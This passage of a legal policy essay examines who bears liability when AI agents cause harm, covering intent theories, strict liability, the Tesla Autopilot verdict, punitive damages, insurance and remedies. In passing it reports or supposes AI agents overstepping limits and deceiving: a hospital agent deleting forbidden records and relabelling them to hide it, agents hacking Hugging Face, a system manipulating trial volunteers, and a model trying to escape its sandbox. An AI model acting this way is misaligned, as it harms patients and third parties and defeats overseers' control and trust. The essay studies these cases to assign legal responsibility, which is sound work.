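These choices rest on several theories about what to do when a program commits an act that would require intent in a person. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards are the simplest answer. They argue that replacing an employee with software should not reduce the care a company owes. If a hospital clerk had deleted the old records to meet a deadline, the hospital would have had to compensate the patient, because the clerk was doing the hospital's work, even if badly. On their view, the hospital should owe the patient no less when the agent takes the same shortcut.

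This works well for compensation but less well for crimes that require knowledge or purpose, because an objective standard cannot establish either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, applied the same substitution to criminal law when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. In remarks that Johnson quotes, he said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, the result would read like an indictment that includes a confession. But the substitution adds a human being who knew what he was doing, which the real case lacks. Ohm seems to recognise this difficulty. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he also told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the hacking laws, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

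Dickinson Wright explains that under the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, not an agent. A company therefore cannot claim that its software was acting for its own purposes. But this does not mean the company intends everything the software does. A driver whose brakes fail does not intend the collision, even though the car is his instrument.

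Other scholars would attribute the program's decision to the company. Mihailis Diamantis argued in "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020) that the law should sometimes treat a corporation as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, he warned, companies could avoid liability by handing decisions to algorithms. American courts already attribute employees' intentions to companies. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for an antitrust offence committed by a purchasing agent who had threatened a supplier against the company's express instructions.

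In the case of the agent's shortcut, the hospital would then have intended to delete its own records, even though it had forbidden the deletion. A court would first have to find that the agent had really decided to delete them. The Claude break-ins suggest that the court could consider whether the agent wrote that the act was forbidden, had a permitted alternative, hid what it had done, and repeated the act in replays after researchers changed the evidence in front of it. The case for such a finding would be strong if the agent had read the prohibition, recorded that the deletion would break it, and then relabelled the files "temporary", but not if it had misread a folder name.

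It is much less clear whose mind such an agent extends. The hospital set the task and the deadline, but the agent learned to cut corners in the developer's training. The hospital also cannot rerun the developer's model under controlled conditions, so another company would hold the evidence about the hospital's supposed intent. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, proposed in 2010 that an AI system might itself be criminally liable. That would avoid the question of whose mind the agent extends, but a conviction would give the patient nothing and would deter only a system trained to avoid convictions.

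A more practical approach is to trace the human choices that led to the act. Dickinson Wright lists the people usually involved with an agent: the developer, the vendor that packaged it, the business that gave it credentials, and the employee who started it. In the hospital, somebody rewarded the model for finished tasks, somebody sold it as ready for medical records, and somebody gave it access to the backups. They all chose deliberately, but none of them wanted the records gone. Tracing their choices therefore helps divide responsibility for carelessness, but it is a poor way to find intent, which is harder to make out at every step. It also shows where a different decision would have prevented the injury.

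Some lawyers compare AI agents with dogs. A dog can choose to bite, but its owner's liability doesn't depend on what the dog intended. Under the traditional common law rule, an owner is strictly liable if he knew the animal was unusually dangerous, and otherwise liable only if he was negligent. California makes owners pay for bites even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

Under the traditional rule, the hospital is strictly liable for the shortcut if its manager had read about the two trial deletions. Knoller's murder conviction shows how much more serious the consequences for an owner can be after repeated warnings. Kajunju's argument about repeated hacks is similar, because nobody can claim to be surprised after the first one. The argument is stronger for software than for dogs, since one dog's bite reveals little about another dog. Thousands of hospitals may be running copies of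 the same model, so a deletion at one is a warning about all the others.

The comparison does not fit the developer well, because a company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it overnight, while a breeder cannot retrain every dog he has sold and rarely pays for what a dog does years after the sale. If the law put all the responsibility on the "owner", the party best able to fix the fault would have none. Some contracts already try to put it on the owner. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can shift the cost between the hospital and the developer, but it cannot bind a patient who never signed it, and the European directive does not let a manufacturer use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

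Of these theories, Ayres and Balkin's helps the patient most because it does not depend on what happened inside the model. Attributing intent to the system makes sense mainly for punishment, and the evidence is not yet reliable enough even for that. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a congressional panel where participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent committed an unlawful act. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the audience that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

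### Objections to strict liability

Objective standards still leave a choice between negligence and strict liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability for the creators of frontier models. A small calculation shows the economic case for it. Suppose that a developer has taken every precaution a court would require, and its agent still injures one patient in every 100,000 record transfers, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss is $10 per transfer. Patients bear that loss under negligence, whereas under strict liability the developer bears it and will probably add it to the price. Now suppose that an undiscovered design would halve the risk for $3 a transfer. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for it, because it would save $5 per transfer in expected losses. A developer liable only for negligence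 has no such reason, because a court could not blame it for leaving out a safeguard that no one had yet invented.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) opposes Hawley's plan on the grounds that the people who commit an act should answer for it. The column compares the plan to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The objection is fair in the hacker's case, at least if the agent was reasonably secure, but it doesn't apply to the shortcut, where the agent acted on its own with no attacker involved.

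The column also warns that heavy liability would slow American companies in their race with China, and several Republican senators raised the competition concern at Hawley's hearing. A liability rule can avoid favouring foreign firms by applying to anyone who sells in the country, as the European directive does. If a foreign manufacturer is out of the courts' reach, the directive lets the victim sue its importer. But a Chinese model that a hospital downloads for free may have no importer, and a judgment against its developer might be impossible to enforce. Strict liability would then fall mainly on companies that courts can reach.

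Developers also worry about paying for their customers' mistakes. If the developer always compensates the patient, the hospital has less reason to keep a backup that the agent cannot erase. The European directive only partly addresses this. The hospital's carelessness does not reduce what the patient gets, but the developer can try to recover a share from the hospital under national law, so a hospital that expects such a claim still has a reason to pay for the backup.

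The objection is most serious for open models, whose weights anyone can download, change and run. A company that sells access can cover an expected loss of $10 per customer by adding $10 to its price. If a free model carried the same expected loss per download, five million downloads would leave its developer with $50 million in expected liability and no sales revenue to cover it. The developer also cannot monitor users, close their accounts or recall the weights. Fewer organisations would probably release models, which would hurt some people who need downloadable models for reasons other than price. Hugging Face, for example, needed one to analyse the attack on its systems.

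The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would accept much of that cost. Its model bill for state legislatures makes developers of open models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version, for five years after release. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill exempts deployers, universities and end users, and cancels contracts that make them cover a developer's losses. Nobody can take back published weights, so the bill at least puts pressure on the decision to publish them, which is the developer's last chance to be careful. But requiring the harm to be foreseeable brings back some of the arguments about fault that strict liability is meant to avoid. The bill also would not help with the hospital's agent, because one patient's two weeks in intensive care would not be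 a catastrophe.

Europe's directive is milder. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. If a hobbyist published a model and a firm turned it into the hospital agent, only the firm would have to compensate the patient. This puts the cost on a business that can test the finished agent and charge for it. It is less clear whether the exemption should apply when a large company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services, and European courts will probably have to decide when that counts as commercial.

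For the hospital's patient, the four measures compare as follows:

| | Who could be liable | What the other side must prove | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The agent's developer, and the maker of a defective model inside it | A defect, an injury and a causal link, with presumptions that can help on defect and causation | Nobody's |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the agent | Every element of an existing claim, usually negligence | Nobody's in a negligence claim. Otherwise the defendant's |
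| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | Operator | That it knowingly ran the agent, and that the agent caused hacking damage recklessly | The operator's, and perhaps the agent's |
| | Developer | That it had reason to know the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | The developer's, though what it should have known is enough |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developer | An unintended action by the model against a third party | Depends on whose intention "unintended" refers to |

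## Who pays, and how much: the Tesla Autopilot verdict, punitive damages and insurance

After a court holds a company liable, it must still decide how much the company owes, and someone must be able to pay. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury found in August 2025 that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was defective. Intent was irrelevant to that finding but central to the amount Tesla owed, because the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which it could do only if Tesla's conduct had been far worse than a mistake.

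### The crash and the missing data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

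According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and never braked. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency brake. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere.

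In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he was not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. This is misuse under product liability law, even though he meant no harm. Tesla hardly needed a special test to discover it, because the system was recording it. A closed-track test can show whether a car keeps to its lane, but not whether its owner stops watching the road after three months of being driven safely.

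The victims struggled to get the evidence. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had seen, then marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla said it did not have the data. In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the car's computer from the highway patrol and hired a hacker, who within minutes found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

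Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company repay what the victims had spent on retrieving it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". The European directive's presumption against developers that disobey a disclosure order would apply whether the company was hiding the data or had merely lost it.

Both sides thought the snapshot helped their case. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, or 91 feet a second, those distances left roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away, so he was in a better position to prevent the crash, as Tesla argued. But the victims' engineering expert testified that an alarm or braking on detection would have prevented the crash or at least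 reduced the speed of impact.

### From $129 million to $243 million

Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives the jury's figures. It put the loss of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owes

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

in compensation. With the punitive damages, that comes to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

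Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. The victims filed their answer in September, and Curley (2026) reported on November 9, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, that Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict.

### How intent came back into the case

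Two strict liability claims reached the jury, one for defective design and one for failure to warn. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct means the defendant knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence means conduct so careless that it amounts to conscious disregard for others' safety, which is close to what other courts call recklessness. In car design cases, Florida courts require a disregard for life comparable to that in manslaughter.

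Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla had been warned. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The victims' experts testified that Cadillac's equivalent already did so through geofencing, which switches a feature off outside approved roads, and that Tesla had the technology to do the same. Bloom also pointed to public statements that arguably exaggerated what Autopilot could do. She wrote that a jury could conclude that Tesla had accepted the danger in order to develop its product and increase its profits.

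The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, argues that punitive damages are unwarranted because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla kept improving its warnings, and the driver was mostly to blame. In 2025, a Florida appeals court accepted similar arguments in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. Bloom answered that the record in *Banner* lacked evidence of what Tesla knew and of what its competitors could do.

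McGee's share of the fault is the weakest of these points, because it measures his contribution to the crash and is not evidence of what Tesla knew. Industry standards are a stronger point, since a company that follows them is at least not indifferent to safety. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the missing features were not customary in 2019, and that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist. The risk of false braking is a real drawback of automatic braking, but not of geofencing.

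Even if Tesla deserved punishment, $200 million may be too much. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap rises to four times for a company that knew of the danger and acted solely for unreasonable financial gain, and it disappears for a defendant that specifically intended to harm the victim. The foundation writes that the victims gave up any claim to the four-times cap. The victims want the court to apply the ordinary cap to the whole $129 million in compensation, which would allow $387 million. The foundation replies that Florida's supreme court has already based the cap on the defendant's own share of the compensation, and that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here.

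| If the appeals court | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds the verdict | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Applies the threefold cap to Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limits the ratio to one to one | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Rejects punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |
| Finds Tesla not liable | None | Nothing |

The Chamber calls the verdict an "innovation tax". *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagreed, telling the court that the prospect of such awards gives companies a reason to build safer products. In 2026, Florida legislators considered a bill that would have limited punitive damages against makers of driving systems to narrow circumstances. According to Electrek, the bill died in committee in March, and the state attorney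 general's office, which is also suing OpenAI, has since made overlapping arguments to the appeals court.

### When compensation deters too little

Punishment is one purpose of punitive damages. Another is to correct for the cases in which an injurer pays nothing. Suppose that a developer's agent causes losses of $1 million each, but the developer pays in only one case in four because the other victims never find out what harmed them or cannot prove it. Each loss then costs the developer $250,000 on average. It will turn down a safeguard that costs $400,000 for every loss prevented, even though the safeguard would save $1 million. An award of four times the loss restores the incentive:

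¼ × $4 million = $1 million.

The award consists of $1 million for the victim's loss and $3 million in punitive damages. More generally, if the injurer pays with probability *q*, the total award should be the loss divided by *q*. A cap on punitive damages of three times the loss is therefore high enough only if the injurer pays at least a quarter of the time.

Intent plays no direct part in this calculation. If a careless company and a malicious one both escape liability three times out of four, they need the same multiple. Deliberate harm will often call for a larger multiple because people who do harm on purpose are more likely to hide it, as the thief does when he overwrites the hospital's server. But accidental harm can also call for a large multiple, since an error such as a wrong entry in a patient's file can go unnoticed for years without anyone hiding it.

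On this theory, the *Benavides* award would be right if Tesla paid in about 18% of comparable cases (42.57 ÷ 242.57). A fatal crash is hard to overlook, but what the software did can be hard to prove, and these victims nearly went to trial without the snapshot. The judge told the jury to consider what Tesla knew, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had. Nobody asked the jury to estimate how often Tesla pays in comparable cases. Hanson Bridgett cites estimates that Tesla is worth about $1 trillion, and the $200 million in punitive damages is 0.02% of that.

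### Weil's proposal for harms nobody could pay for

Some harms would be so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, and after the worst there might be no courts left to hear a claim. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for frontier models, proposes making developers pay for such risks in advance, through punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

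Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

$1 trillion / 100,000 = $10 million.

A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. The remaining $9.9 million falls on everyone else. If the same decision also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm that the developer can pay for, a court could recover the difference in that case by awarding

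1,000 × $9.9 million = $9.9 billion.

That is nearly everything the developer has, before it has compensated anyone. How well the proposal works thus depends on how common the smaller harms are, which Weil calls warning shots:

| Chance of a payable harm | Warning shots per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $990 million | Yes |
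| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $9.9 billion | Barely |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $99 billion | No |

Weil's example of a warning shot is an AI system that runs a drug trial, has trouble finding volunteers, and manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the problem. Some of them suffer severe side effects. Money can compensate for the injuries, but the incident also shows that the system deceives people to reach its goal. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face would be a candidate for the same reason. The hospital's mistyped folder doesn't qualify because an agent following a faulty script doesn't indicate a wider danger.

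In a written exchange about *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil added that the extra damages should apply only to the extent that the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Locking one database after the agent's shortcut protects only that database, while training the model to stop when a check fails also makes much worse shortcuts less likely.

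### Objections to the proposal, and Weil's replies

One objection is that a jury cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil replies that jurors already put figures on pain and suffering, and would hear experts from both sides. He argues that their estimates need not be precise, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay.

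That reply is only partly convincing. In the example, the award would be $9.9 billion if jurors accepted one expert's estimate of 1 in 100,000, but $99 million if they accepted another's of 1 in 10 million. Developers would also still pay too little on average, because a developer keeps the difference when jurors guess too low, but pays only until it is bankrupt when they guess too high.

Weil concedes that the proposal would fail if warning shots were rare. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic would produce none. He also concedes that the proposal gives developers a reason to suppress small incidents without reducing the large risk. As a backup, he would require developers to carry insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that underrates the risk would then have to persuade an insurer before it could train or release the model.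 He told AXRP that the largest policies seem to cover around $10 billion, so insurance would not remove the need for punitive damages.

The law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that did not occur. He thinks courts could change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to. A legislature cannot lift the constitutional limit on punitive damages, though. If the patient in the hospital story received $1 million in compensation and the court added $9.9 billion in punitive damages, the ratio would be 9,900 to one, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine to one will survive. In 1993 it upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to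 punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of the catastrophes Weil describes would be outside it.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, arguing that it should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He told AXRP that the advantage of liability is that the government need not know which precautions work, but he accepts that liability cannot deal with every danger. For example, no one could sue a developer for provoking its rivals into a careless race by publishing a model, the kind of structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

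### Whose intent an insurer looks at

For most victims, whether the defendant's insurer will pay matters more in practice. The standard American business liability policy excludes injury that is expected or intended "from the standpoint of the insured", so a company that deliberately burns down a rival's warehouse can't claim for the damage. In the hospital case, the insured is the hospital. The hacker's malice doesn't trigger the exclusion, because the hospital's policy doesn't cover him, and neither does the agent's choice to delete the records, because the hospital didn't want them deleted.

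California's supreme court reached a similar result in 2018, in a case about human conduct. A construction company's employee had sexually abused a student, who sued the company for careless hiring and supervision. The court held that the injury could count as an accident under the company's insurance policy even though the employee had acted deliberately.

This is a problem for theories that treat a program's decision as its owner's. If the law held that the hospital intended whatever its agent intended, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the patient might recover less even though the law had judged the hospital more severely. Punitive damages raise the same problem. Florida and California both forbid companies to insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so that the wrongdoer feels the punishment. The victim can then collect only as much of those damages as the wrongdoer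 can afford.

### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage, regardless of anyone's intent. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, quotes the definition of generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including code. The hospital's agent easily fits this definition, but a program that only scores job applicants may not.

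*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) cites a still broader clause, used by some insurers, that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. The clause would apply to the script, the hacker's order and the shortcut, because the agent carried out the deletion in each case. Another insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" exclusion for the policies that protect company directors and professional firms. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), that exclusion applies even to a customer's failure to notice that somebody else's material came from an AI system.

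It is unclear how many policies now contain such clauses. Big "I" quotes a prediction that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's wording immediately, but in July 2026 Insurance Journal was still describing insurers' interest as growing. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may fill part of the gap these clauses leave, by paying for business lost when an AI system fails. The car rental firms lost business in this way when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

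A few companies, among them Munich Re and Armilla, sell insurance specifically for AI. This insurance works best for ordinary errors, because an insurer can measure how often a model fails and set the premium accordingly. Past losses from attacks are a poorer guide to future ones, because attackers adapt. Insurance also depends on losses that mostly happen at different times, as they do when individual technicians mistype folder names. Misalignment can cause many losses at once, because a thousand hospitals that run the same model may all be harmed by the same misaligned behavior in the same month.

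### The nuclear model

The United States met a similar problem with nuclear power, because utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators responsible for accident claims, required them to buy insurance and committed the government to backing them for larger losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the required private insurance as covering $50 million to $65 million, but it now covers about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to around $16 billion. The act limits liability to that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

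Shared payment gives each company a stake in the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Insurers also examine the plants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that they make a considerable effort to price each site's risk. AI developers in a common fund would have a similar reason to worry about a careless competitor. But they would also need to let rivals or insurers see how they train and contain their models, and none has shown much interest in doing so.

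The fund would cover only a small part of the worst losses. If six developers each promised $2 billion on top of $1 billion in insurance, it would hold $13 billion, or 1.3% of a trillion-dollar harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the same point about reactors, where the liability cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage. Weil rejects a cap for this reason. He argues that a cap makes sense if the aim is compensation, but that it removes a developer's incentive to prevent harm beyond the capped amount.

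A fund also needs a clear event that triggers payment. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If the trigger were the amount of harm, victims would at least not have to prove whether a criminal, an engineer or the model caused it.

### Contracts that move the loss to the customer

The contract between the developer and the hospital usually determines which of them bears the cost. Suppose it limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, $60,000, and the hospital pays the patient $1 million. Even if the agent's training caused the deletion, the hospital cannot recover the other $940,000 from the developer. If the contract also has an indemnity clause, the hospital must reimburse the developer if the patient sues the developer and wins. If the hospital's insurance also excludes AI, the hospital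 bears the whole cost, even though it had no part in training the model.

Such terms are reasonable for harm that the customer can prevent. The hospital can check its technicians' scripts, and a developer that covered harm from those scripts would have to charge careful hospitals for the mistakes of careless ones. The terms are much less reasonable for misalignment, because only the developer can retrain the model. The developer and the hospital should probably share responsibility for hijacked agents, since the developer can make a model harder to fool and the hospital can limit what a fooled model can reach.

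California's supreme court held in 2025 that such clauses cannot cap damages for a wilful injury, and the state's courts generally do not let a company disclaim liability for gross negligence in advance either. A hospital that wanted to escape the $60,000 limit would therefore look for evidence that people at the developer knew of the shortcuts and sold the agent anyway. The agent's notes about breaking the rules would not be enough unless a court attributed them to the developer.

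### Remedies other than money

The *Benavides* jury could award money but could not order Tesla to geofence Autopilot. The victims wanted more than money. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done.

Regulators can demand changes that a jury cannot. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings for inattentive drivers. A software recall costs far less than replacing a faulty part and reaches almost every car within weeks. It does not always work, and within months the federal safety regulator was investigating whether Tesla's update was adequate. Electrek reports that another investigation, covering 3.2 million Teslas, is now one step away from a forced recall of the company's more advanced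 driving software.

A regulator can also forbid a company from using a system. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The commission did not have to show that Rite Aid meant to accuse innocent people. A ban suits a company that has shown it can't use a tool carefully, but others can still buy the tool.

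| Remedy | Error | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall or software update | Works well if engineers can find the fault | Closes a known weakness until attackers find another | May block one harmful act and leave the habit behind it |
| Withdrawing the model | Often excessive for a fault that an update can fix | Attackers can switch to another model | The safest choice while the cause is unknown, but impossible once people have downloaded the weights |
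| Retraining | Useful if the error comes from the training data | Can teach the model to refuse, at some cost to legitimate users | Addresses the cause, but needs new tests that the model does not recognise |
| Restoring data | Repairs the loss if a backup survived | Cannot make stolen data secret again | Repairs the loss if the agent could not reach the backup |
| Banning a user | Pointless, unless the user is habitually careless | Useful against identifiable customers, less so against stolen keys | Pointless, since the user did not choose the act |

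Of all the remedies, courts are least prepared to supervise retraining. A judge can verify that a company has closed an account or restored a file, but not that retraining has stopped a model's behavior. In one set of Anthropic's tests, the successor to Claude Mythos 5 no longer tried to break out of its sandbox, which is encouraging, but Anthropic both trained the model and designed the tests. A court that ordered retraining would need an independent evaluator with access to the new version, and would probably have to keep the case open long enough to see how the model behaved in real use.
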